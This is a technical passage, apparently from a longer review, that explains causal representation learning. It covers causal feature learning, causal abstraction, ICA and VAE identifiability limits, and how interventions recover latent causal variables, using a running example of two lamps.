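The fourth step is needed because neural networks are easy to fool. A search like the one in step 3 often finds a slight change of pixels that flips the network's prediction but makes no difference to the viewer. In the loop, each such failure becomes a training example. The procedure looks for the smallest change, which is meant to leave the rest of the image alone, but it does not check that S has stayed the same.

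Chalupka and his colleagues first tried this on simulated images with at most one horizontal and one vertical bar, and random noise in about 3% of the pixels. The small network had one hidden layer of 100 units. In the first round, almost 40% of its edits failed to change the cause. After twenty rounds, about 6% failed, and the program had learned to add or remove horizontal bars and ignore vertical ones, even though the vertical bars were correlated with the behaviour.

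For the second experiment they used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and human viewers. The behaviour was whether a person says an image contains a particular digit. They trained one network per digit, each on 2,500 images of that digit and 2,500 of others, and had each network edit 1,000 images to switch their category. In every round, 200 paid annotators each labelled 250 edited images. This gave five opinions on each of the 10,000 images, and the majority decided. The error fell over the rounds while the edits grew larger, since turning a 9 into a 0 means redrawing whole strokes.

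The MNIST digits test the theory less well than the bars do. People produced the MNIST labels by looking at the images, so the labels already record the images' effects on viewers, and the experiment contained no spurious correlate for the program to reject. The experiment does show that the editing loop works with real viewers. The evidence that the method can separate a cause from a correlate comes from the simulation, whose designers had included a clean horizontal bar for the method to find.

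### When a coarse model matches a detailed one

The bars are a special case of the question of when a coarse causal model faithfully summarizes a detailed one. In 2017, Rubenstein and colleagues proposed the test described earlier, and Beckers and Halpern tightened it in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2019). Researchers call this relation between the two models causal abstraction, and some now use it to interpret neural networks.

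Let τ be the function that turns a detailed state into a coarse one. In symbols, the test is that, for every detailed intervention x it covers,

τ(outcome of do(x) in the detailed model) = outcome of do(τ(x)) in the coarse model

Rubenstein and colleagues require that intervening in the detailed model and then summarizing the result give the same probability distribution as summarizing the intervention first and carrying it out in the coarse model. Beckers and Halpern require the two results to agree under each setting of the background factors. They also derive the coarse interventions from the summary map τ, so that the modeller can't choose them separately to make the requirement easier to meet.

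The four kinds of image in the table can serve as the detailed states. We can choose τ to record only whether there is a horizontal bar and to leave the firing as it is. Showing an image with just a horizontal bar makes the neuron fire with probability 0.83. If we summarize this intervention first, it becomes "horizontal bar: yes", and the coarse model can also give 0.83 for that. An image with both bars has the same summary and the same effect. The two kinds of image without a horizontal bar both give 0.17. A coarse model with two entries therefore reproduces the effects of all four interventions.

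If τ counts the bars, images with no bars or two bars cause no trouble, since showing the first gives 0.17 and showing the second gives 0.83. But "one bar" covers both an image with an effect of 0.17 and another with an effect of 0.83. The coarse model can assign only one number to "one bar", so no choice of number passes the test. Passive records would not reveal the problem, because in them the chance of firing rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1 with the number of bars.

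The causal partition is the coarsest grouping of the images that passes this test for the neuron, because merging any of its groups would combine images with different effects. Causal feature learning can therefore find an abstraction, while the general theory only provides a way to check a given one.

### Working with a summary that loses too much

Most summaries used in practice probably fail the test. A program that compresses a photograph to a few dozen numbers throws information away, and usually nobody knows whether the lost information matters for the outcome. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, work out what can still be inferred from such summaries.

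In their example, two insurance companies sell three plans. One cheap plan leads to an approved claim 90% of the time, and the other only 10% of the time. The expensive plan also leads to approval 90% of the time. An analyst who records only "cheap" or "expensive" can't determine the effect of choosing a cheap plan, because the approval rate depends on which cheap plan it is.

Xia and Bareinboim give the question a definite meaning by treating "set the plan to cheap" as a soft intervention, one that leaves part of the choice to chance. The intervention picks a cheap plan at random, in the proportions already found at each company. At company 1, 80% of cheap plans are the good one, so the chance of approval is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At company 2, the proportions are reversed and the chance is 0.26. If the companies are the same size, a cheap plan leads to approval half the time.

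This answer is correct for a policy that moves people to cheap plans without changing the mix of plans within each company. It doesn't help a customer choose between the two cheap plans, and it goes out of date if a company changes its mix. For medium total cholesterol, the same method would give the observed rate of heart disease, 61%, which neither drug would produce.

Merging values also complicates the causal graph. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. After the analyst merges the cheap plans, the company still helps predict approval among people with a "cheap" plan, because it indicates which one they probably have. The coarse graph therefore needs an extra arrow from company to approval. If a hidden factor affects both the plan and some other variable, the graph may also need new hidden confounding between the plan and the outcome. An effect that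 could be estimated from passive data in the detailed model may then be impossible to estimate in the coarse one. Xia and Bareinboim prove that their rules add exactly the arrows that are needed in general. Standard methods can then be applied to the enlarged graph to determine which questions can be answered from the data. The analyst still has to know the coarse graph and which of its variables have lost relevant detail.

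They tested the extra arrows on coloured MNIST digits. A digit influenced a coloured image, which in turn determined a colour label, and the summary kept only whether the image was light or dark. A model with the original arrows never learned the right answer, however many samples it had. With the extra arrow, the error shrank as the data grew and was lower than that of a model using the full images. In a second test, programs had to generate images in which digit and colour were confounded, with zeros usually red and fives usually cyan. An earlier method by the same researchers worked with a 16-number summary but failed with a single bit. The new method produced suitable images even from one bit, because it fills in the missing detail at random with the right frequencies.

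### Variables for one outcome at a time

Causal feature learning requires intervening on whole images, so it suits questions about how images affect viewers. It can't be used to find out how lamp A affects lamp B. No image of the room affects lamp B, so the causal partition correctly puts every image in one group, which doesn't help identify the lamps.

The original method also needs a named outcome. Chalupka's thesis relaxes this requirement by grouping effects as well as causes, putting two detailed effects in the same group if they are equally probable under every cause. Given maps of east-west wind over the equatorial Pacific and maps of sea surface temperature, the program found groups that matched known climate patterns, with westerly winds linked to El Niño, a warming of part of the ocean, and easterly winds to its cold counterpart, La Niña. A person still had to choose wind as the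 cause and temperature as the effect. Because nobody can run experiments on Pacific winds, the output was a causal hypothesis, though it agreed with climate science.

Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, argue that grouping by probabilities alone puts the boundaries in the wrong places. In their invented example, smoking Marlboros leads to death before 50 with probability 0.026, and smoking other brands with probability 0.024. The definition puts the brands in separate groups, although hardly anyone would care about the difference. It also treats death before 50 and death after 90 as the same outcome, because the two are equally probable within each group of smokers and among non-smokers.

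The complaint about cigarette brands applies more to the definition than to the working program, which clusters estimated values and could well merge two brands this close together. The complaint about ages of death is harder to answer. Kinney and Watson propose using the decision-maker's utilities, numbers that express how good each result is for her. They group outcomes that she values equally whatever the cause, and they divide actions into those that are optimal and those that are not. This keeps early and late deaths apart, but it puts every suboptimal action into one group, which doesn't help someone who can't take the best action.

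Both proposals make variables depend on a purpose. Chalupka thinks this is correct and rejects the idea that there is one true way to divide the world into variables. People sort what they see into faces and objects, but an insect may do better with brightness, edges and motion, because it has different tasks. Similarly, the wind maps would normally fall into different groups if the outcome were average income in the United States instead of ocean temperature. This also fits the cholesterol example, in which total cholesterol was a good variable for one disease and a bad one for another.

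Causal feature learning is convincing for one outcome, but it is hard to extend to a single model of several. Suppose one neuron responds to horizontal bars and another to any bar. The method would build a suitable variable for each. But an image with a horizontal bar contains a bar, so the first variable cannot be on while the second is off, and the pair fails Woodward's requirement that variables in one model can be set independently. An analyst could replace both with one variable that has three values: no bars, only a vertical bar, and a horizontal bar with or without a vertical one. Each further outcome may split the images into finer groups, and with enough outcomes every image could end up in its own group.

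## Why observation alone cannot reveal the variables: results up to 2019

Causal feature learning cannot find the two lamps. An older line of research treats quantities like the lamps as latent variables, which generate the data but which nobody measures, and tries to infer both these variables and the mixing function from the images. These methods are unsupervised, meaning that they get only the raw data, without labels or any record of what people did to the system. Researchers hoped that a model that could account for the data with a few hidden quantities would recover the true ones.

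Whether observation alone can reveal a model's variables depends on whether the model is identifiable. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. They use a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A program draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and shows heads if the number is at least 0. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no algorithm can learn more than that ratio from the tosses, however many it observes.

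### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis, or ICA, is the method that gave researchers most reason for optimism. Hyvärinen and Oja (1999), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce it with two people who talk at the same time in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices s1 and s2:

- x1 = a11 s1 + a12 s2
- x2 = a21 s1 + a22 s2

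The analyst knows neither the voices nor the weights. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers both if the voices are independent of each other and at most one of them follows a bell curve.

Suppose, for example, that each source takes every value between −√3 and √3 equally often. A plot of s1 against s2 then fills a square. If the weights are 2 and 3 for one microphone and 2 and 1 for the other, a plot of the recordings fills a parallelogram with edges in the directions (2, 2) and (3, 1). The analyst can read the weights, apart from their scale, off the edges.

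Most sources don't have such sharp edges. But a sum of independent quantities usually looks more like a bell curve than the quantities themselves, so practical algorithms search for the weighted sum of the recordings that looks least like a bell curve. A common measure of this difference is kurtosis, which for a quantity y with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is E[y⁴] − 3. It is 0 for a bell curve, −1.2 for either of the sources above and −0.6 for an equal mixture of the two, so the search ends at a pure source. The order, scale and sign of the sources remain unknown. For example, doubling a voice and halving its weights gives the same recordings. Researchers usually regard these ambiguities as harmless.

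The method fails if both sources follow bell curves. The plot of s1 against s2 is then a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation, and every mixture has a kurtosis of 0.

### Variational autoencoders

Weighted sums are too simple for most cameras. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced a model that uses neural networks instead, the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its decoder turns a short list of latent numbers, z, into an image. Its encoder does the reverse, and gives a mean and a standard deviation for each latent number, in effect a guess with error bars. Training repeats four steps:

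1. The encoder computes the means and standard deviations for an image x.
2. The program draws a value of z at random from the distribution they describe, q(z | x).
3. The decoder tries to rebuild the image from z.
4. The program adjusts both networks to increase E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The expression in step 4 is a lower bound on the log probability that the model assigns to the image. The expectation term, E, rewards accurate rebuilding of the image. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one distribution is from another, and here it penalizes guesses that differ from the prior, p(z). Under the usual prior, the latent numbers are independent standard normal variables.

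After training, researchers usually take the encoder's means as the learned representation. They hope for disentanglement, in which each number follows a single factor, such as the size or colour of an object. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, describe six variants that add pressure in this direction:

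- β-VAE multiplies the KL penalty by a number β greater than 1. This limits how much information the latent numbers carry about the image, and pushes their overall distribution towards independence.
- AnnealedVAE begins with a tight limit on information and relaxes it gradually, so that the encoder can pick up one factor at a time, beginning with the one that most improves the rebuilt image.
- FactorVAE and β-TCVAE add a penalty only for statistical dependence among the latent numbers, known as their total correlation. The two differ in how they estimate it.
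- DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II push the correlations between latent numbers towards zero. DIP-VAE-I does this for the encoder's means, and DIP-VAE-II for the values drawn at random.

All six rely on independence as a sign that the model has found the right factors.

### Three models of the same images

The lamps in the room are not independent. As before, their brightnesses Z1 and Z2 follow standard bell curves with a correlation of 0.8, and the image is X = g(Z1, Z2). The brightnesses would have the same distribution whichever lamp drove the other, and so would the images, so the images alone cannot reveal which lamp drives the other.

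Now define two other variables:

- W1 = (Z1 + Z2)/√2
- W2 = (Z1 − Z2)/√2

The variances of W1 and W2 are (1 + 1 + 1.6)/2 = 1.8 and (1 + 1 − 1.6)/2 = 0.2. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent, because they are jointly bell-shaped. The brightnesses are Z1 = (W1 + W2)/√2 and Z2 = (W1 − W2)/√2, so a decoder that computes these and then applies g produces exactly the same images from W1 and W2 as g does from Z1 and Z2. Spirtes applied the same kind of redescription to the particles, but an analyst who has only images has no original description to compare it with.

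| Model | Equations | What happens if someone raises a variable by 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A drives B | Z2 = 0.8 Z1 + 0.6 N | Raising Z1 raises Z2 by 0.8. Raising Z2 leaves Z1 alone. |
| B drives A | Z1 = 0.8 Z2 + 0.6 N | Raising Z1 leaves Z2 alone. Raising Z2 raises Z1 by 0.8. |
| Sum and difference | W1 and W2 independent, with variances 1.8 and 0.2 | Raising either leaves the other alone. |

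Suppose both lamps start at their average brightness, 0, and someone turns lamp A up to 1. The next images will show average brightnesses of 1 and 0.8 if A drives B, or 1 and 0 if B drives A. The sum-and-difference model has no variable for lamp A. Raising W1 by 1 gives brightnesses of 0.71 and 0.71, and raising W2 by 1 gives 0.71 and −0.71. In this model, turning up lamp A by itself is therefore a joint intervention on W1 and W2.

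More images cannot help to choose among these models, because the models all assign the same probability density to any given image. Someone who initially thought A was twice as likely to drive B as B was to drive A should still think so after seeing a million images.

A VAE that fits the images perfectly can't return the two brightnesses, because its prior requires independent latent numbers and the brightnesses have a correlation of 0.8. It could return V1 = W1/√1.8 and V2 = W2/√0.2. It could also return Z1 and N from the model in which A drives B, since they are independent and determine the image. Rotating either pair by any angle gives another solution. The total correlation is zero for all these solutions, so the penalties in FactorVAE and β-TCVAE are the same for each.

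### Proofs for arbitrary mixing

ICA works for sources that, unlike the lamps, don't follow bell curves, but avoiding bell curves isn't enough when the mixing function can be any smooth, reversible function. Georges Darmois published a construction in 1952 that shows why, and Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalized it in 1999. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, 2001) gives the details.

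Take any two related measurements, such as people's heights and weights. Keep height as it is, and replace each person's weight with the share of people of the same height who weigh no more:

y = P(weight ≤ this person's weight | this person's height)

A y of 0.9 means that the person weighs at least as much as 90% of people of that height. At every height, y is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is independent of height. Height and y together still determine weight. They are therefore a valid pair of independent components, and an analyst could claim that they are the hidden sources of the data. But starting with weight instead of height would give a different pair, and so would starting with height plus weight or any other suitable combination.

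With more measurements, the construction continues by ranking each new measurement among cases that agree on all the components so far. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. The analyst can also stretch each component to give it any distribution. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that the false components can therefore have exactly the same distributions as the true ones, so even knowing those distributions in advance would not help. The argument assumes that the cases are independent draws with no order in time.

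Locatello and colleagues, who presented their work at a conference in 2019, proved a version aimed at disentanglement. Let z be a list of two or more independent factors with a probability density. Their theorem states that there are infinitely many reversible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although a change in any one factor changes every coordinate of f(z), except perhaps at a negligible set of points. The proof constructs such a function in four steps, here for two factors that are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

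1. Replace the value of each factor with its rank, the share of cases with a lower or equal value. For these factors, this changes nothing, so a case with values (0.9, 0.5) stays as it is.
2. Replace each rank with the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. The case becomes (1.28, 0).
3. Rotate the result, for example by turning (a, b) into (0.8a + 0.6b, 0.6a − 0.8b), which also flips one axis. This gives (1.03, 0.77). The round cloud of cases looks the same as before.
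4. Undo steps 2 and 1. The case ends up at (0.85, 0.78).

If only the first factor changes, from 0.9 to 0.5, the result moves from (0.85, 0.78) to (0.5, 0.5), so both coordinates change. Because any rotation that mixes all the coordinates has the same effect, there are infinitely many such functions.

Suppose that in one world the factors z generate the images, and in another the entangled factors f(z) do, through a decoder that first undoes f. The images have the same distribution in both worlds, so they give an unsupervised method no information about which world they came from. A representation that separates the factors in one world therefore mixes them in the other. Locatello and colleagues describe this result as perhaps unsurprising, given earlier work on ICA and causality. They add to that work by showing that the alternative factors can be as entangled as possible while still matching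 the prior.

### The experiment with 12,600 models

A proof about arbitrary data does not show whether the methods work on the data that researchers use. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training all six variants on seven sets of images, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each combination, for a total of 12,600 models. A random seed determines the random parts of training, such as the networks' initial weights. Repeating the experiment would take about two and a half years on a single graphics processor.

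The images were 64 by 64 pixels and showed simple shapes, cars or toys. One set had shapes against random patches of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*. Every model had ten latent numbers and the same network design, so differences in design could not explain the results. The researchers knew the true factors behind each image, so they could compute six existing measures of disentanglement. The mutual information gap, for example, takes the two latent numbers that carry the most information about a given factor and measures how much more the first carries than the second.

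No method was consistently better than the others. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in the scores, method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. These shares varied a lot. For one measure, method and strength together explained 93% of the variation on the images with *The Scream* but only 4% on the cars. In many cases, a run with a poor penalty strength beat a run with a good one because it had a luckier seed.

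This would matter less if researchers could recognize a good run without knowing the true factors, but Locatello and colleagues found no way to do so. Scores that need no labels, such as the accuracy of the rebuilt images and the training objective, had no clear relation to disentanglement. They also tried picking the method and penalty strength that did best on data with known factors, then using these settings with a new seed. On the same images and the same measure, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on different images and to 54.9% when the measure also changed, which is little better than chance.

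Most of the penalties reduced correlations among randomly sampled latent values. But the encoder's means, which researchers use as the representation, often became more correlated under stronger penalties. DIP-VAE-I was an exception, because it penalizes correlations between the means directly. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (2020), the extended version of the study, adds that a representation can count as disentangled by one measure but not by another.

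The study also found no reliable sign that representations with better scores let a program learn from fewer labelled examples. Few of the models were reliably disentangled, so this finding is weaker than the others, and Locatello and colleagues advise caution about it.

The test covered a single family of network designs and mostly artificial images, so other designs might do better. But it favored the methods in one respect, because the true factors were few, independent of each other and free of confounding, as the penalties assume. Factors that affect each other, like the lamps, would violate that assumption.

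### When the latent variables affect each other

Without the assumption of independence, the two brightnesses are again a possible solution, but so are many wrong answers. Suppose that ten latent variables reach the data through unknown weighted sums. If they are independent and don't follow bell curves, ICA recovers them up to order, scale and sign. If they are independent and do follow bell curves, any rotation of them fits the data equally well, which leaves 45 angles undetermined. If they may depend on each other in any way, every reversible 10 by 10 table of weights gives another solution. Ten of the table's 100 entries account for harmless changes of scale, which leaves 90 undetermined.

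A causal model narrows this down by requiring independent noise terms, but ICA then finds the noise terms rather than the variables. Finding the noise terms is very useful when the data contain the variables. An analyst can rewrite Eberhardt's linear model, x = Mx + e, as x = (I − M)⁻¹e, where M still holds the strengths of the arrows and I is the identity matrix. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that ICA can recover (I − M)⁻¹ when the noise does not follow bell curves. If the graph has no loops, the analyst can then match each noise term to its variable and determine the arrows.

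If a camera mixes the variables using unknown weights A, the images are X = A(I − M)⁻¹e, and ICA recovers only the product A(I − M)⁻¹. The analyst can't tell which part of this product comes from the camera and which from the causal arrows between the variables.

Suppose that lamp A's drift and the sensor's jitter are both spread evenly over a range, so that ICA works. Let P_A and P_B be the patterns of light that the lamps throw on the image at unit brightness, with the image equal to their weighted sum. Substituting Z2 = 0.8 Z1 + 0.6 N gives

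X = Z1 P_A + Z2 P_B = Z1 (P_A + 0.8 P_B) + N (0.6 P_B)

ICA finds the patterns P_A + 0.8 P_B and P_B, up to scale. The first pattern could equally come from one lamp that drives another through a sensor or from a single fixture that lights both places. Both arrangements produce the same images, but disconnecting the sensor in the first would change them. The result that made ICA attractive, recovery from observation alone, therefore doesn't extend to hidden variables that affect each other unless the analyst knows more about how they produce the images.

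### What assumptions about the mixing can add

Locatello and colleagues accept that neither real images nor neural networks are arbitrary. Cameras obey optics, objects occupy connected regions, and networks learn some functions more easily than others. Their theorem rules out a method that is guaranteed to separate the factors for every possible generative model with independent factors, but it allows a method to succeed on data with a particular structure. Such a method needs a bias, a preference for some solutions over others, and the preferred solution has to be the one that matches the data.

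The lamp example shows that a training bias can favour the wrong variables. A standard VAE encoder estimates a separate variance for each latent variable and treats the errors as uncorrelated. Among models that fit the images equally well, training therefore favours those in which the errors really are uncorrelated. If the decoder is linear with weight matrix D, and the camera adds noise with variance σ² to every pixel, the errors are uncorrelated when I + DᵀD/σ² is diagonal.

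If the two lamps light separate parts of the image equally strongly, only V1 and V2, the rescaled sum and difference of the brightnesses, satisfy this condition, apart from changes of order and sign. The VAE would therefore learn "overall brightness" and "balance between the lamps". Both would seem sensible to someone varying them and watching the decoder's images, but neither corresponds to a lamp.

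The same bias would recover the lamps if they were independent and lit the image with different strengths. If they were independent but equally strong, every rotation would satisfy the condition, and which one the model learned would depend only on the random seed. This calculation applies to a very simple decoder, but it shows how a VAE could succeed on one set of images and fail on another that looks much the same.

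Other researchers state their assumptions about the mixing function and prove what follows. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja describe post-nonlinear mixtures, in which the sources first combine in weighted sums and a separate nonlinear function then distorts each sum, as a faulty microphone might. Under weak conditions, analysts can recover the sources to the same extent as in ordinary ICA. For two sources, researchers can instead assume that the mixing function is conformal, meaning that it preserves angles at small scales. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that this assumption, together with some further ones, determines the sources up to a rotation.

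A restriction on the mixing function is useful only if it still allows realistic functions. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that a mixing function that preserves small distances as well as angles can only be linear, which would exclude most cameras. Their review lists several later compromises, including 2021 work that limits how many measurements each latent variable affects and 2022 work on piecewise linear functions.

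Many of these restrictions would not help with the lamps. A mixing function made of linear pieces keeps that form if the latent variables are rotated first, and so do post-nonlinear and conformal functions. Since rotating independent bell-shaped variables doesn't change their distribution either, such restrictions cannot distinguish between the rotated solutions. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, say that in the linear case the aim is to find assumptions that no longer hold after a rotation.

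Their example is the assumption that every latent variable has at least two anchor features, which are measurements that depend on that variable alone. In the room, this holds if at least two pixels receive light only from lamp A and at least two only from lamp B. The assumption rules out W1 and W2 as the latent variables, because every pixel lit by either lamp depends on both W1 and W2. If the image is a weighted sum of the lamps' patterns plus independent camera noise, an analyst who relies on this assumption can recover each lamp's pattern and the correlation of 0.8. The assumption is plausible for lamps in separate corners but much less so for the weather or the tone of a letter, which may affect everything in the data.

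Even then, the analyst has recovered only the variables, not the causal relation between them. To find out which lamp drives the other, if either does, the analyst needs another kind of information. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, for example, uses pairs of images from before and after an intervention.

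## What interventions and other extra information can recover: theory from 2020

If images alone cannot reveal the two lamps, the analyst needs other information, and since about 2020 researchers have proved dozens of theorems about what information is enough. Schölkopf and colleagues set the agenda for this work in 2021 by calling the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations a central problem for AI. They argued that a program with such variables would cope better with changed conditions. It would also need fewer examples in a new setting, because most of what it had learned would still hold.

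Their argument assumes that the world consists of separate mechanisms, and that altering one does not alter the rest. From this they derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that a change in the world usually alters only a few mechanisms. For example, if someone puts a stronger bulb in lamp A, the sensor that controls lamp B still works as before. The analyst can use the hypothesis to compare candidate variables, because a change should show up in only one or two equations if the variables are right but may look like several changes at once if they are wrong.

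### One change in three models

Suppose someone takes control of lamp A and replaces its drift with independent noise of variance 4, leaving the sensor plugged in. The camera then records a second set of images. Researchers call each set of data collected under one condition an environment. If A drives B, the equation Z2 = 0.8 Z1 + 0.6 N still holds. The variance of Z2 rises from 1 to 0.64 × 4 + 0.36 = 2.92, and its covariance with Z1 rises from 0.8 to 3.2. The three models that fitted the first set of images equally well now look very different:

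| Model | First environment | Second environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A drives B | Z1 has variance 1; Z2 = 0.8 Z1 + noise of variance 0.36 | Z1 has variance 4; Z2 = 0.8 Z1 + noise of variance 0.36 |
| B drives A | Z2 has variance 1; Z1 = 0.8 Z2 + noise of variance 0.36 | Z2 has variance 2.92; Z1 = 1.10 Z2 + noise of variance 0.49 |
| Sum and difference | W1 and W2 have variances 1.8 and 0.2 and are independent | W1 and W2 have variances 6.66 and 0.26 and covariance 0.54 |

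Only the first model accounts for the new images with a single change. The reversed model requires changing both equations, and the variables in the third model are no longer independent.

The images don't strictly refute the second and third models, because several mechanisms could have happened to change together. An analyst who knows that only one thing in the room changed can rule this out. If she doesn't know that, the hypothesis makes it a reasonable guess, but it could be wrong, since a surge in the mains voltage would alter both lamps at once.

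### Why one intervention per variable

A whole family of models still fits the images after lamp A is changed. Let V = Z2 + cZ1, where c is any number. In both environments, V = (0.8 + c)Z1 + 0.6N. A model with the variables Z1 and V therefore also puts the whole change into the equation for Z1, and it produces the same images if its mixing function first subtracts cZ1 from V. If c = −0.8, the model has no arrow from Z1 to V. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) starts from an example of this kind. One latent variable causes another, and an intervention cuts the variance of the cause to a quarter. A second model with no arrow gives exactly the same covariances in both environments.

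Determining c requires disconnecting the sensor and varying lamp B at random. This is a hard intervention, so the variable it acts on must become independent of lamp A. Z2 does, but V still contains cZ1 and its covariance with Z1 is c, so V meets this condition only if c = 0.

A soft intervention isn't enough. Suppose dirt on the sensor reduces its weight from 0.8 to 0.3. The weight of Z1 in V then falls from 0.8 + c to 0.3 + c, which is a single change whatever c is. If soft interventions can't create new arrows, this excludes c = −0.8, so the analyst learns that A affects B, but not which quantity B is.

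Squires and colleagues prove the general version for linear latent models and linear mixing. Ordinary data plus one hard intervention on each latent variable are enough to recover the variables, the graph and the target of each intervention. With soft interventions, the analyst recovers only which variables are ancestors of which, so she can't tell a direct effect from one that passes through a third variable. They also prove that, in the worst case, models remain indistinguishable if even one variable lacks an intervention. In other cases the data can still be informative. If someone disconnects the sensor and leaves lamp A alone, for example, the data show that the changed variable has a cause, although preliminary calculations suggested that they don't determine the strengths of the effects.

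The proof works with the inverse of the covariance matrix, known as the precision matrix. In terms of the lamps' own brightnesses, changing lamp A alters this matrix in only one place:

Θ_A − Θ_0 = [−0.75, 0; 0, 0]

Here the semicolon separates the two rows, and −0.75 is 1/4 − 1, the change in one over the variance of Z1. In terms of pixels, the same difference is −0.75 hhᵀ, where h is the list of weights that reads lamp A's brightness off an image. The analyst can therefore find h without knowing where the lamp is. The full procedure has four steps:

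1. Compute the precision matrix for each environment and subtract the one for the ordinary data.
2. Look for a difference of rank 1, which means that it has the form of a single vector times itself, as above. The target of that intervention has no causes. A target with causes gives rank 2.
3. Remove the directions already found, and look for differences that have rank 1 after the removal. These belong to variables whose causes are already known. Repeat until none are left.
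4. Use the fact that each intervention cut its target off from its causes to remove any remaining mixture, such as the cZ1 in V.

All of this requires at least as many measurements as latent variables. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) shows that one hard intervention per latent variable can be enough to recover the graph and its weights even with fewer measurements, as when two microphones record three voices. The noise must not follow bell curves, because covariances alone no longer contain enough information. The analyst still can't recover the latent variables' values at any given moment, because there are more values than measurements.

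### When the camera is not linear

Linear mixing suits lamps in fixed positions, but few other scenes. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) allows any smooth, reversible mixing function, but requires the latent variables to form a linear model with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, as the lamps do.

Their proof compares how probable an image is in two environments. The probability density of an image depends on the lamps and on how much g stretches or squeezes the space of brightnesses at that point. Because g is the same in both environments, the stretching cancels out of the ratio. For the change to lamp A,

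ln[p_A(x) / p_0(x)] = 0.375 Z1² − 0.69

A classifier that learns to tell the two sets of images apart must learn this ratio, and so it must learn Z1², whatever the camera does. If someone disconnects the sensor and gives lamp B independent noise of variance 1, the ratio becomes

ln[p_B(x) / p_0(x)] = (Z2 − 0.8 Z1)²/0.72 − Z2²/2 − 0.51

which contains both Z2 and the strength of the arrow into it. Buchholz and colleagues turn this into a training method by giving the last layer of the classifier the form of these expressions.

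One hard intervention per variable is provably enough to recover the mixing function, the variables, the graph and the intervention targets, up to order and scale. If every intervention instead changes only the noise of a variable that has causes, any graph fits the data. The result also fails without an assumption about the distribution of the noise.

Perhaps the most surprising exclusion is do(Z2 = 2), the textbook hard intervention, which holds lamp B at an exact value. With a general camera, it provides too little information. The new images all come from the thin slice of possible room states where Z2 = 2, and a wrong mixing function can differ from the true one outside that slice without changing any of the data. Setting the lamp to random values avoids this problem.

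Other researchers make different assumptions. Squires and colleagues report that Kartik Ahuja and colleagues rely on these same fixed values, one per variable, and need polynomial mixing functions. Burak Varıcı and colleagues use the score, which is the gradient of the log density. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares earlier theorems and reports that, with linear mixing and soft interventions, their method recovers the order of the ancestors, or the whole graph if the latent model is nonlinear enough. Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues allow both a general mixing function and a general latent model, but they need two hard interventions on each variable, and the analyst has to know which two environments belong together.

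### Pairs, sequences and views

In all the results so far, the images in different environments are unrelated. An analyst who has matched images can make weaker assumptions about the variables. Locatello and colleagues showed in 2020 that an analyst can separate independent factors by using pairs of images that share some of them. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* extends this to factors that affect each other.

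Each pair shows the same system before and after an intervention, with all the noise unchanged except that of the target. Moving lamp A from 0 to 1 brightens lamp B by exactly 0.8, because the jitter N stays the same. Disconnecting the sensor and setting lamp B at random leaves lamp A unchanged. The pairs therefore fall into two families of different shape, and the analyst can sort them without labels. The candidate V = Z2 + cZ1 fails because a hard intervention on it should give it a value unrelated to the earlier state, but after an intervention on lamp B, V still contains the old value of cZ1.

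The theorem allows nonlinear effects and nonlinear mixing. It requires that interventions be hard and random, that each act on at most one variable, and that every variable be a target in some pairs. The analyst then recovers the graph and each variable, up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each. In the paper's example of a row of dominoes, a model that records whether each stone is standing, counting from the front, is equivalent under the theorem to one that records whether each has fallen, counting from the back.

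Programs that learn from such pairs by searching over explicit graphs tend to get stuck on wrong ones, because the variables and the graph are each hard to learn without the other. The paper's method therefore learns the noise terms first. If someone moves lamp A, both brightnesses change, but of the two noise terms, Z1 and N, only Z1 changes. If someone sets lamp B, Z1 stays the same, and the value of N that would explain B's new brightness changes. The noise terms thus show which variable someone intervened on.

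The requirement that the noise stay unchanged is hard to meet. A video of a person handling objects may come close, but a biologist who destroys a cell to measure it cannot measure the same cell again.

Methods that use time sequences have weaker requirements. CITRIS, a method by Phillip Lippe and colleagues, uses videos labeled with the variables someone has just intervened on. It assumes that effects take at least one frame to appear. Suppose lamp B responds to lamp A one frame late. When someone touches A, Z2 behaves as usual in that frame, but V = Z2 + cZ1 changes at once unless c = 0. Since the label lists only A as a target, c must be 0. If the sensor reacts within a frame, this argument fails, because Z2 also changes at once. BISCUIT, a later method from Lippe and colleagues, replaces the labels with a record of an agent's actions, such as the movements of a robot arm. It assumes that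 at each step the agent either interacts with a given variable or doesn't.

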